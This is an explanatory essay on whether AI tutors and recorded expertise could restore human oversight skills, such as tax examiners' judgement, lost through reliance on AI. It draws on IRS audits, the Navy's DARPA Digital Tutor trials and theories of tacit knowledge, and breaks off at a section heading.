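# Could AI tutoring and written-down expertise speed the relearning of lost oversight skills?

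## What oversight skill is and how it is lost and relearned

A tax examiner decides which returns to audit and then checks whether their figures are right. Safety inspectors, financial auditors, court staff and investigative reporters also judge whether what other people have claimed or built is sound. AI systems now do part of this checking, and people who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it. Some hope that AI can also help restore these skills, by teaching staff and preserving what departing experts know. Others think it would restore very little, or leave staff as dependent on AI as before.

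At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, experienced examiners trained in tax law used to decide which returns to examine, which items to question, and how to go about it. The agency calls this work classification. In 2017 it began developing machine-learning models (programs that learn patterns from data) to find suspicious individual returns. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the agency, reports that the model replaced the manual process and that the IRS moved 14 human classifiers to examination work. IRS management estimated that the extra examinations could produce about $26.1 million in additional tax assessments a year.

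That trade seems sensible on its face, but the auditors also found that the IRS had no process for telling whether its models did better than the methods they replaced. Audit results can partly answer that question, but they cover only the returns picked for audit. Finding the bad returns the model missed takes a person who can read a return without the model's help.

Suppose that an examiner has accepted the model's selection for six years, opening the returns it ranks highest and leaving the rest. Then Congress changes the tax law, taxpayers fill in their returns differently, and the ranking is no longer much use. She now has to choose among a few thousand returns herself. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar worry among IRS officials, who said that a fall in the number of audits could leave the agency with too little data to retrain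 its models when a new law changes how people comply.

Oversight skill is the ability to examine a claim, a case or a system and judge it correctly without relying on the party or tool under examination. An examiner does not check a tax return by asking the taxpayer's accountant whether it is right, or check a model by asking it whether it chose well.

Oversight skill is best measured by unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the AI switched off. In many jobs this would be an odd thing to measure. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, repeats the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became common, never learned to operate without it, and do not need to. Overseers do need unaided skill, because a second check is only useful if it can reach a different result from the first. If a model misses 10 of every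 100 fraudulent returns, an examiner working separately misses 20, and their misses are unrelated, about 2 in 100 get past both. If the examiner simply follows the model, 10 get past both, and her check adds nothing. A shared error is a mistake that the human checker and the AI both make on the same case. Only a checker who can do the task alone has much chance of keeping such errors rare.

GAO found that in most of the IRS's systems for compliance and fraud, the AI produces a risk score or recommendation, and an official reviews it and decides whether to go ahead. Automation bias can weaken this review. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People fall into it because they like mental shortcuts, because correcting the machine takes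 effort, and because they think its judgement is better than their own.

One lapse of this kind does no lasting harm to the person's ability, but a habit of it may, because each recommendation she accepts unchecked is a case she did not work through. Tsim and colleagues attribute doctors' loss of skill to the accumulation of such shortcuts, each reasonable on its own. Bengio and colleagues report the argument that weaker decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI systems in critical sectors, though they call such effects highly speculative for now.

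### The veteran, the recruit and the empty office

An office can lack oversight skill for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The examiner above is a veteran whose skill has decayed. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, and there are signs of it in doctors after some months of working with AI. She faces relearning, which means regaining a skill she used to have rather than learning it for the first time. Tsim and colleagues regard decay as the most straightforward kind of loss to treat, at least in principle, because the remedy is to restore the practice that the AI displaced. It is also the easiest to notice, since an office that kept her old results can compare them with new ones. The IRS case shows how decay could happen but is not evidence that it has. TIGTA audited the models, not the staff, and the 14 classifiers went on to examine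 returns, which keeps much of the same judgement in use.

A recruit who joined last year has no lost skill to relearn. If the model has done the selecting since his first day, he may be a case of never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. People often learn through dull early tasks. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites economists who have begun to model a workplace in which automating entry-level tasks keeps juniors from learning their craft. Nobody will be warned by a drop in the recruit's scores, because he has no earlier scores to compare them with. He needs teaching from the beginning, with returns to practise on and somebody to correct him. So far people have argued for this risk more than they have documented it. Even in medicine, where the term has caught on, Tsim and colleagues find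 no direct evidence of never-skilling among trainees.

The same person can be a veteran in one area and a beginner in another. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that clinicians with long general experience may still lack a firm mental picture of a particular illness. Similarly, an examiner who has spent twenty years on small-business tax returns may be a beginner with cryptocurrency.

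An office can also lose all its experts, and the IRS has moved in that direction, though it has not gone that far. Sahadi (2026), in *What are your chances of being audited*, reports that just over a quarter of its tax examiners, and the same share of its revenue agents, left in the layoffs and resignations of 2025. She doubts whether enough experienced people remain to select and audit the returns that AI flags. In October 2026, Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, put the year's new hires at more than 4,000, with total headcount mostly unchanged after the cuts. New hires still need someone to teach them and someone who can tell whether they have learned the right thing.

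GAO's report includes an example of such a gap. In the first half of 2025, the Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency repeatedly asked IRS officials to justify individual contracts. Some of the questions were hard to answer because the procurement staff who knew the technical details best had left. Those details were ordinary working knowledge that nobody had thought to save. Knowledge capture is a deliberate effort to record what experts know. Unlike practice or teaching, it has to happen before they leave.

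### What experts can write down

Some of an expert's knowledge is codified, meaning it is recorded in a form that others can use without its author, such as manuals, rules, case files or software. For example, a handbook might tell tax examiners to compare the wages on a return with the employer's own filing, which newcomers can do on their first day. The rest is tacit knowledge, which the expert uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. An experienced examiner might correctly judge that a restaurant's costs look too tidy for that sort of business, even though she could not have listed beforehand what she was looking for.

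Know-how that has not been written down differs from know-how that cannot be, and theorists of tacit knowledge draw finer distinctions. Some know-how stays unrecorded only because nobody took the time. FedScoop reported that, according to GAO, the IRS had not finished documenting the AI models that sample returns for one of its audit programmes, and so could struggle to "retain organizational knowledge". The documentation was incomplete even though a statistical model is about as easy to describe fully as anything in a tax office. Much of the dispute over AI and relearning is about whether the experienced auditor's eye for a tidy restaurant is merely undocumented in this way or could not be captured in any document.

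### Help with the task and help with learning

AI can pass on expertise as an assistant or as a tutor. An AI assistant is set up to get the task done, so it gives the answer when the user asks. If a tax examiner uploads a return and asks what is wrong with it, the assistant lists three suspect lines with a reason for each. An AI tutor is set up to teach, so it asks questions, gives hints, sets problems and holds back answers. Given the same return, the tutor first asks the examiner which lines she would challenge. If she misses the car expenses, it suggests she look at the mileage, and it shows its own list only after she has committed to hers.

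The same model can act as a tutor or an assistant. Fan treats the difference as a matter of degree, on a scale that runs from delivering answers, through hints and feedback, to evaluating the person's own attempt. The role does not determine how carefully the user works, since a bored trainee can click through a tutor's hints without thinking and a careful one can verify every line of an assistant's answer.

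Good results with an AI's help don't prove that a person has learned anything. Suppose the examiner finds 60 of every 100 faulty returns on her own in January, then finds 85 while working with an assistant from February to May. The 85 is the joint result of her and the assistant, so her manager would be wrong to conclude from it that she has improved by 25. When the system goes down in June, she might find 70, 60 or 50 on her own, and any of these would be consistent with the spring results.

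Fan puts the distinction into symbols. *Y* is the immediate output, here the 85. *K*₀ and *K*₁ are the person's unaided capability before and after a period of use, and what she has learned is the difference between them:

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

Measuring *K*₁ requires testing her with the tool off. The test should also come after a delay and include unfamiliar problems, because psychologists use "learning" to mean change that lasts and carries over to new conditions.

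*Y* and Δ*K* may diverge because the parts of a task that feel like hard work, such as recalling a rule or catching one's own slip, seem to help form the skill. Psychologists call conditions that demand this work desirable difficulties. An assistant that takes over those parts raises output but removes the practice. Conversely, a trainee who struggles through a tutor's problems may perform worse than her colleagues that week and better a month later.

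Researchers who compare groups of learners usually report the result as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread of scores within the groups). If people who trained with a tutor average 70 points on a test, people who trained without one average 65, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect size is 0.5. An effect size is of little use for judging oversight skill without knowing whether the learners had the AI available during the test.

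### Where the positions part

Optimists argue that AI tutors can give every learner the practice and correction that a handful of experts never could, and that written-down knowledge can replace the people who left, so that relearning the skills takes months instead of years. Some sceptics answer that the judgement a good overseer needs is mostly tacit, so neither a manual nor an AI system built from manuals can teach it. Other sceptics worry more that staff who relearn their work from the AI they used to rely on may still need it afterwards.

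These positions disagree on several questions. One is how much of rebuilding an office consists of teaching. Rebuilding also takes hiring, vetting and a long run of real cases under supervision, and a tutor that halves the hours of instruction doesn't shorten those steps. Another is whether skills learned with AI last once the AI is off, which matters most for recruits, who have no older skills to fall back on. A third is how much of experts' judgement a capture project can record, which is most pressing for offices whose experts have left or soon will.

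Learners may also learn the AI's errors. Tsim and colleagues call this mis-skilling and think it dangerous because it looks like learning, both to the learner and to others. An examiner who picks up an AI tutor's blind spot along with its good advice will feel more competent, and in most respects she will be. Ordinary testing may not reveal the fault, and if the AI's own answers serve as the marking key, the errors she learned from it will be marked correct.

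## The case that AI teaching would shorten the rebuild

Most of the returns a tax examiner reads over twenty years teach her little, because they resemble returns she has already read. The unusual ones that change how she works may come along a few times a year, and she never finds out whether she judged some of them correctly. People who expect AI teaching to shorten a rebuild think this shortage of instructive cases accounts for most of the time it takes to become an expert. They argue that skill grows through varied and difficult problems with prompt feedback, so a tutor that supplied such problems one after another could give a learner years' worth of experience in weeks.

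Fletcher and Morrison (2014) make this argument in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, an evaluation of a computer tutor for US Navy technicians. They grant that experts rely on tacit knowledge, and they propose to reproduce the experience it comes from instead of trying to put it into words. A technician who learned to distrust a misleading symptom by seeing it in many forms can't necessarily explain how she recognises it, but a course can show beginners the same forms. The expert only has to recall the cases and say how they turned out, which is easier than explaining her judgement.

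A good human tutor can already teach this way, but the expense of one-to-one tutoring stops most employers from trying it. Classes cost less but fit individuals badly. *Adapting Learning with Digital Tutoring* (Fletcher, 2018) cites studies in which the slowest learners needed three to five times as long as the fastest to reach the same objectives. Since the 1960s, researchers have been trying to make computers adapt to each learner as a tutor does.

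Sherlock, an early attempt at AI teaching, trained technicians to find faults in a test stand that the US Air Force used for checking aircraft electronics. According to Fletcher and Morrison, assessments found that 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved performance on difficult and rare diagnostic tasks about as much as four years on the job. The rarity of the tasks explains much of the ratio. If a fault occurs twice a year, a technician sees it eight times in four years, but a computer can present it eight times in an afternoon. The comparison leaves out everything else technicians learn in four years of work, including how to diagnose common faults. The figure also comes from publications co-written by Lesgold, the first author of the paper that described Sherlock.

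### How the Navy's tutor was built

The best-documented case is the Digital Tutor, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) commissioned for the Navy. DARPA reviewed technical training across the Department of Defense, listed 42 fields worth the investment, and chose the training of sailors who keep ships' computers and networks running. About 2,000 recruits a year trained for that job, but the fleet still sent some 5,000 problems a year ashore because its technicians could not solve them. DARPA wanted recruits with no background in the subject to reach the level of experienced technicians within the 16 weeks the Navy already allowed for initial training.

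The developers began by observing and interviewing technicians in the fleet whom managers, peers and subordinates had identified as experts, to learn which problems and experiences had built their skill. They then looked for civilian specialists in each topic, such as routers or operating systems. Because a person can know a subject thoroughly and still teach it badly one to one, the developers auditioned the specialists in half-hour sessions with a typical student and picked 24.

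These 24 tutors taught the course one-on-one to 15 sailors, except for the first week, which the software could already teach. Twelve sailors finished, and the other three left for disciplinary or health reasons. Finding the tutors and running the course took about half of the project's funding. The developers recorded the sessions, and afterwards a content author, usually one of the tutors, went through the recordings with an engineer and worked out how the software should teach each topic. The team built the program a segment at a time, tried each segment on learners and revised it until it worked.

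In the finished course, a sailor repairs faults on real Navy software. The program's Inference Engine estimates from his steps what he understands and what he has misunderstood, and its Instruction Engine uses that estimate to choose a next problem meant to fill the gaps. A Conversation Module discusses the work with him in text, mostly by asking questions. It asks him to explain right answers as well as wrong ones, and asks for more detail when he is vague. If he gets stuck, it goes back to something he has already mastered and asks whether it applies. It rarely gives a correct answer or a direct hint, and it never spells out a misconception. If he slips on something he knows well, it lets him carry on until he notices.

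Suppose a trainee restarts a mail server when the fault is in the directory that turns network names into addresses. An assistant would point to the directory. Under its rules, the Digital Tutor would instead ask what he expected the restart to fix and what happened when he tried it.

Everyone spent about a week on each topic, and fast learners got harder problems instead of finishing early. The sailors worked with the program for six hours a day, then spent two hours in a study hall with a Navy instructor, in groups of about five. An expert often joined the last study hall of the week to go over whatever the sailors had found hardest. During the day, the software could also call in an instructor when a conversation went beyond what it could handle.

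### What the final test found

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre, ran the main assessment as an outside evaluator in March and April 2012. It compared three groups of 12. The first group had just finished the 16-week tutor course. The second had completed 35 weeks of classroom and laboratory training and were the first 12 in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam. The third were technicians with an average of 9.6 years in the fleet, whose commands had named them as the people others went to for help. Nobody had the tutor during the tests, so the scores measure what people could do without its help, although the teams could consult their notes and reference discs while troubleshooting.

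In the troubleshooting exercise, which lasted two and a half days, teams of three sailors worked on faults drawn from a file of about 20,000 that ships had reported to experts ashore. Tutor-trained teams solved 104 of the 140 problems they attempted (74%), fleet teams solved 52 of 100, and classroom-trained teams solved 33 of 87 (38%). The evaluators also counted harmful changes that teams left in the system, and found 0.30 per problem for the tutor-trained teams and roughly one per problem for each of the other groups.

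Fletcher and Morrison report these effect sizes, where a positive number favours the tutor-trained group:

| Exercise | Who was scored | Against fleet technicians | Against classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 4 teams per group | 4.19 | 7.98 |
| Written knowledge test | 12 people per group | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| Interview with a review board | 12 people per group | 1.07 | 0.89 |
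| Network design | 2 teams per group | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Security | 4 teams per group | −0.97 | −0.03 |

The network design figures come from the report's detailed results. Its executive summary gives 0.74 and 1.52 for the same comparisons. Neither pair of figures is strong evidence, because each group had only two teams.

The troubleshooting effect sizes of 4 and 8 are almost unheard of in education. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012), an earlier report on the same test, puts the advantage at 0.85 over the fleet and 1.13 over the classroom. Both reports use the same scores but divide by different measures of spread. The smaller figures come from dividing by the spread of scores from one problem to the next, which was about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 5. The larger ones come from dividing by the spread among the total scores of four teams, which was narrow. Education research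 normally uses the spread among individual learners, but that wasn't possible here because the sailors worked in teams.

A trial in November 2010 avoids this difficulty. Twenty sailors who had completed the seven weeks of the tutor then available, and 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course, each worked alone on 15 faults. Out of a possible 75 points, the tutor group averaged 26.6 and the classroom group 5.7, with many classroom graduates scoring zero. The effect size of 1.86 is still very large, and it is a better guide than 4.19 to what the tutor did for one person. Even the tutor group earned only about a third of the points, which shows how hard the faults were.

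### From faulty networks to tax returns

Each group had only twelve people, but the gap in troubleshooting is wide enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. The choice of problems is a bigger worry. The evaluators drew the faults from reports that ships had sent ashore because their technicians could not solve them. The exercise therefore left out most of the work that fleet technicians do competently every day, where nine years of experience should count for more. The written test may also have put them at a disadvantage. They scored below the classroom graduates on it, and Fletcher and Morrison acknowledge that technicians on large ships often specialise and that their later training is uneven. The result supports the claim that 16 weeks of this teaching beat nine years at sea on hard faults across the whole field, but it doesn't show that the recruits were better technicians overall.

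The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the tutor from that of the syllabus. The Digital Tutor covered everything in the Navy's standard course and its 19-week replacement, but went further into the underlying concepts, so some of its advantage over classroom teaching may come from more ambitious content. Results from the human-taught version suggest that much of the gain predated the software. Its 12 graduates outscored fleet technicians on the written test by an effect size of 2.09. They also did better on troubleshooting, though that difference could be due to chance. On this evidence, the software mostly made a very good human course repeatable, which is very useful to an organisation that has to train thousands.

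All the learners were beginners, so the result applies most directly to people like the tax office recruit who has never selected returns himself. Nobody tested the tutor on people like the veteran examiner whose skill has decayed. She might need only a fraction of the course, and a program that estimates what each learner knows should find that out quickly, but this is a guess. The sailors took the final tests straight after the course and then left for their ships, so the tests don't measure how much they retained.

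Network faults suit this kind of teaching unusually well because it is usually clear within minutes whether a repair worked, and the instructor can then recreate the fault for another attempt. Settling whether a tax deduction was false may take months of correspondence. A tax agency could build exercises from closed audits, where the answer is known, but those files leave out the returns that nobody thought to examine. Tax law also changes more often than the principles of networking, so a tutor built on old cases would need revising each time.

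The security exercise comes closest to an overseer's work, and the tutor-trained sailors did not do well on it. Troubleshooting starts with a report that something has gone wrong, but in the security exercise each team had to search a system the evaluators gave them for violations, such as compromised passwords and viruses, much as an auditor checks accounts that nobody has complained about. Fleet teams found and corrected 69% of the violations, compared with 44% for the tutor-trained teams and 45% for the classroom-trained teams.

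Fletcher and Morrison blame the missing expert. The Navy had recalled the principal security specialist soon after the human-taught course began, his substitutes were weaker as both teachers and specialists, and much of the material ended up as lectures. Fletcher and Morrison take the poor result as support for the method, because the tutor failed where they had not been able to follow it. That is plausible, but open-ended searching may also depend more on years of experience than repair does, which would explain why the classroom graduates, who had different teachers, did equally badly. With four teams in each group, the gap between the fleet and the tutor-trained sailors could even be chance. The exercise can't separate these explanations, and an inspectorate would want to know which is right before relying on a tutor.

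The human instructors further complicate the claim. Morrison and Fletcher state that none of the five assessments involved purely human or purely computer-based training. The instructors ran the study halls, stepped in when the software signaled for help and passed on the habits of Navy life. They did not all have to be masters of the subject, since the tutor's students outscored Navy instructors on a written test after four weeks. An office that has lost its experts could perhaps manage with instructors of that kind, at least for the daily sessions, but the Navy also had specialists to bring in at the end of the week.

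### What became of the tutor

The Navy adopted the system with the goal of training 800 sailors in three years. According to the Navy News Service, it signed a contract in December 2014 to buy the tutor as a commercial service, and the first class of 18 graduated in September 2015. By then the tutor was the middle stage of a 27-week course, while the older route had taken 37 weeks. That saving of a little over a quarter is modest compared with talk of turning years into months. Advocates would reply that the larger saving comes later, in experience that graduates no longer need to gain at sea. The Navy planned to check this by gathering feedback from the fleet, but it doesn't seem to have published any results.

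DARPA's contractor also adapted the course for former service members looking for civilian work. IDA (2017) reports that 97 of the 100 people who started the 18-week version finished it. It also reports that the 86 who looked for jobs earned an average of $73,000, a typical salary for technicians with three to five years' experience. Fletcher gives the same salary but counts 77 job-seekers, and he calls the programme an approximate replication of the Navy result.

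It is a loose one, because the programme had no comparison group and salary is an indirect measure of skill. The students were also unusually able. Their average score on the armed forces' aptitude test was at about the 87th percentile, and 44 of the 101 people accepted had a bachelor's degree. The outcome is impressive for people who had mostly never worked in the field, but a selective employer might have achieved some of the same result by hiring them directly.

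Nobody independent of the project appears to have repeated the original experiment, perhaps partly because outsiders can't tell how to. Andy Matuschak, who studies and designs tools for learning, complains in his notes that the published details are "too scant to build on". In *DARPA Digital Tutor*, he identifies the likely builder as Acuitus, a small Californian company, and quotes a press report that it had received more than $50 million from US government agencies. That sum covers the company's government funding in general, so the tutor itself may have cost less. Acuitus has continued to offer IT training, and claims that its graduates' salaries have risen by an average of 14% a year over five years. Matuschak notes that a former member of the team has since founded a company that seems to focus on mathematics for young children.

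As far as the public record shows, official enthusiasm for digital tutors has lasted longer than official use of them. Fletcher (2017), in *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise*, reports that participants at a workshop held by IDA and the National Academies that year agreed the technology was ready for wider and more routine use. A year later he wrote that the best way to move it out of the laboratory "remains undetermined". DARPA (2022) was again asking for ideas on how AI could help adults learn complex subjects such as cyber defence, ten years after students taught by its own tutor had outperformed the fleet's technicians.

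### How it compares with other tutoring systems

Other tutoring systems have produced useful but much smaller gains. Fletcher summarises two reviews that predate chatbots. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review covered 27 studies and found an average effect size of 0.59. A larger 2016 review by Fletcher and James Kulik found an average of 0.66 across 50 systems, which would move a learner from the middle of the group to about the 75th percentile. Individual results ranged from −0.34 to 3.18 after the reviewers had pulled in the most extreme values. Fletcher is hardly a neutral judge of digital tutors, since he also evaluated DARPA's, but his review's average is close to VanLehn's.

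In VanLehn's review, tutoring systems that responded to each step of a learner's solution had an average effect size of 0.76, while those that intervened more finely, within steps, averaged 0.40. Fletcher suggests that the coarser help may have forced learners to think harder about how to solve the problem, which fits the Digital Tutor's practice of holding back answers. He also compares four systems that researchers had tested on both basic facts and concepts. The average gain was 0.08 for facts and 0.65 for concepts. An office might therefore do best to teach its forms and filing rules with cheap drills and keep the tutor for cases that need judgement.

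Human tutoring now looks less effective than it once did. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils taught one-to-one scored two standard deviations above those taught in a class, and designers of tutoring software have aimed for that gain ever since. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites a recent review of carefully designed studies of human tutoring in schools, which found a typical gain of about 0.37 standard deviations.

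The Digital Tutor's 1.86 for sailors working alone is nearly three times what a good tutoring system usually achieves. It taught learners for six hours a day, had an exceptional budget, and drew on specialists whom its developers had chosen for their teaching. An agency that bought an ordinary tutoring product should expect something nearer 0.6.

It is hard to say how many months that would save, because converting an effect size into time requires knowing how fast learners normally improve. If examiners normally improve by 0.3 standard deviations in each of their first few years, a tutor that adds 0.6 saves two years. If they normally improve by 1.2 in the first year, the same tutor saves six months. Sherlock's figure and the Digital Tutor's comparison with the fleet are valuable because they measured teaching directly against time on the job. Tax agencies and inspectorates would need their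 own comparison, starting with a record of how fast their staff improve without a tutor.

### What language models change

Today's optimists say that the remaining obstacle was cost, and that language models have removed most of it. Older tutors needed specialists to put a subject into a form that software could reason about and to program how the software would interpret a learner's actions. Fletcher and Morrison described the Digital Tutor as expensive to develop and, at the time, expensive to use. They doubted that trainers without programming skills could ever build a tutor for such advanced aims, and they thought full conversation with a computer was still out of reach. A language model can now hold that conversation, write practice problems, respond to answers phrased in the learner's own words, and follow plain-English instructions about when to withhold help, so a training officer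 can set up a passable tutor without an engineer.

Even an expensive tutor may pay for itself. Fletcher and a colleague estimated in 2010 that the classroom route cost about 62% more per learner than the Digital Tutor, after counting the seven years of on-the-job training that classroom graduates would need to catch up. The estimate holds only if the tutor replaces those seven years and there are enough learners to spread the development costs. Most oversight bodies are much smaller than the Navy. A city's restaurant inspectorate might train five people a year, and it could afford a tutor only if the software were cheap.

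But about half of the Digital Tutor's funding went to finding good human tutors and running their course, so a language model that made the programming free would have cut the total by half at most. The rest paid for the time of people who knew the subject and could teach it, and an agency that has just lost a quarter of its examiners is short of such people.

An optimist could answer that a language model has already been trained on a great deal of expert teaching and can also replace the 24 tutors. The course's security module is some evidence against this, since it lacked a first-rate expert and produced the weakest results. But a shortage of interactive practice may also explain those results, and a language model could provide plenty of practice. Somebody would still have to check that the practice problems were realistic and the answers correct. The Navy could draw on its file of 20,000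 reported faults, and a tax agency on its closed audits, but smaller offices may have kept very little that a tutor could use.

The claims made for the newer tutors go well beyond the evidence. The National Academies' report says that tutors based on language models could reproduce some of the benefits of personal teaching "at much lower cost and at scale", including in workforce training. It also says there is not yet much clear evidence of how such tutors affect learning, compared with either a human tutor or no tutor, and it lists inaccurate tutoring advice among its concerns. It proposes research on whether an AI tutor combined with a few hours of human tutoring could match intensive one-to-one teaching for less money.

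Work on AI tutoring for adult trainees has started. *Harnessing AI to Build a Skilled, Competitive Workforce* describes a pilot in which the American Institutes for Research, a research organisation, put an AI tutor into a course for entry-level computer support staff, a field close to the Navy's. It reports that the tutor costs less than human-led instruction and is showing promise, but gives no figures for the cost or for what the trainees could do by the end.

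## The case that expert judgement resists being written down

The Navy's developers could not program their tutor until they had found experts and recorded them teaching. Several philosophers and sociologists doubt how much of an expert's ability any record can hold. They argue that an examiner could not pass on her judgement just by explaining what she knows, even with enough time. If they are right, an office that interviewed its departing staff would keep their procedures but lose much of what made them good at the job, and an AI tutor built from the interviews could not teach what was missing.

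The modern argument starts with Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He could ride a bicycle and swim, but he could not tell anyone how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. His explanation was that whenever we attend to one thing, we rely on many others that we notice only in passing, as a reader follows the meaning of a sentence and barely sees the letters. According to Polanyi, we can describe what we attend to, but we are unsure or ignorant of what we merely rely on. If we turn our full attention to one of those details, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole.

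This suggests why interviews with experts can go wrong. When the tax examiner distrusts a restaurant's return, she is attending to whether the owner is honest while relying on dozens of small features of the page. If an interviewer asks which features, she looks at them one at a time, and each seems innocent. She may then give a plausible reason that had little to do with her suspicion. But Polanyi's point concerns only what she can report about herself. A colleague who compared the returns she challenged with those she passed might still find the pattern.

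The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the stronger claim that experts do not follow rules at all, even quickly or unconsciously. In the 1980s he and his brother Stuart described five stages of becoming skilled. A novice follows rules that anyone can apply without experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice he starts to recognise situations, and an expert sees what to do without working it out. On this view, if somebody presses an expert for her rules, she falls back on the ones she learned as a beginner, and a manual or program based on them will produce only a beginner's performance.

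Dreyfus was attacking the AI of his day, which ran on rules that programmers had taken from experts. His description of expertise fits many people's experience of their own work, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could write a useful account of that work. An equation can predict where a falling stone will land, even though the stone does no calculation. Similarly, a rule might describe an examiner's choices well enough to teach from, even if she uses no rules herself.

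### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, work he published in 1974. Decades later, he decided that he had been treating three kinds of tacit knowledge as one. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) distinguishes them by what stops people from putting them into words.

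Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe but haven't, because they may be keeping it secret or may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot explain, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals pick it up by living in it. Examples include the rules of a language and knowing how to ride in traffic, which depends on what other road users expect.

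In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who knows. Much of what the laser builders could only learn in person turned out to be relational, the kind that could in principle be written down. So when people in an office say "you have to sit with her to learn it", that doesn't show that nobody could write it down.

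He thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He sees no way to do the same for collective knowledge with what we know now, though he allows that some genius may yet explain how social life works. His argument still leaves plenty of knowledge that could be captured, and how strongly it applies to an inspectorate depends on how much of good judgement is collective.

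### A loan file that is too tidy

Bank examiners work for regulators and check whether a bank's loans are as sound as the bank claims. Imagine an examiner with eighteen years' experience who opens the file on a $2 million loan to a small building firm. Every document is there, and the bank has graded the loan as healthy. She tells the recruit beside her that the file is too tidy. When he asks what she means, she can't explain much further.

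Some of what she has noticed could go in a manual. The bank lends at most 80% of a property's value, so this loan needed a valuation of at least $2.5 million, and the valuation came in at $2.51 million. That means little by itself, but the same valuer has cleared the required figure by less than 1% on four other loans in the sample. The notes of four site visits, supposedly made months apart, contain the same misspelling. She could tell recruits to compare valuations with the minimum each loan required and to read visit notes side by side, but she never has because she assumes everyone does this. This is relational knowledge, and a patient interviewer with the file at hand should be able to get most of it from her.

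Her sense of what an ordinary file looks like is harder to put into a manual. She has read thousands, and the ordinary ones for builders' loans are messy: a visit slips by a week, a supplier disputes an invoice, somebody scribbles a phone number on a memo. She notices within half a minute when the mess is missing, before she has read any page closely, but she couldn't list what ought to be there because it differs every time. The recruit would start to see it too if he worked through forty files with her, including some that later proved false. This trained eye is the nearest thing in desk work to Collins's somatic knowledge, though it isn't a close equivalent of balancing on a bicycle. An AI tutor could plausibly run the same exercise if the regulator had kept the files and knew how the loans turned out.

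Collins analysed the work of a master baker and concluded that machines could do a great deal of it, but could not judge how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. The examiner makes a similar judgement when she decides whether a loan file is too tidy. Her threshold depends on how banks of this size keep their records, on what her colleagues forgave as harmless last year, and on whether they would think a query reasonable or a waste of the bank's time. It also changes with circumstances. If the bank buys software that assembles its loan files automatically, every file becomes tidy and tidiness is no longer a warning sign. Examiners notice such changes by arguing over cases, often without anyone deciding on a new standard. The recruit learns the standard by taking part, for example when he flags a file, sees an older colleague shrug, and adjusts.

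The regulator could write down this year's threshold, but readers of the note would not know when to stop trusting the threshold. A program that compared each file with the latest ones could detect that files had generally become neater, but somebody would still have to know whether the cause was new software or a new kind of fraud.

*Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a discussion of Collins's ideas, explains that he locates this kind of knowledge in society and sees individuals as feeding on it like parasites. If he is right, an office loses little of this knowledge when one veteran retires, because her colleagues still share it. If most of them leave within a year, the office may lose nearly all of it, and bringing one of them back would not restore it.

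### When nobody is left to pass it on

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that the world could, in an important though qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons, contrary to the common view that the knowledge will always exist. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old, the tacit part of the skill would disappear with the people who had it. Anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent the weapons instead of copying them.

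MacKenzie and Spinardi draw their evidence from history and from interviews with designers. Their newspaper article that summer, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, points out that the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American design from a spy, and that Stalin gave the work top priority. The Soviet project still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American project. Designers at two American laboratories insisted that their large computer programs, which held the most explicit account of the subject anywhere, did not remove the need for human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and falling.

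The comparison of years is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war, and the authors acknowledge that producing the materials took a massive effort, so nobody can say how much of the four years was spent making up for missing know-how. The designers also had an interest in being hard to replace. The newspaper version describes the relearning as akin to the original invention, whereas the journal article claims only that it would share some features of reinvention. An inspectorate should rely on the article's more cautious claim.

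Even so, the argument has lasted. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the processes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Supporters of disarmament therefore hope for this kind of loss, which a tax agency would want to avoid.

If the argument holds for oversight bodies, rebuilding becomes sharply harder when the last expert leaves, rather than steadily harder as each one goes. An office that shrinks from forty experienced examiners to ten can still seat every recruit beside someone who knows the work, though it will train fewer at a time. An office that loses all forty has to work out again what good examining looks like. Most oversight bodies, unlike weapons laboratories, can borrow people from elsewhere. A state bank regulator that lost all its examiners could ask a neighbouring state for two of theirs, who would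 bring a shared standard with them, though one formed on other banks.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

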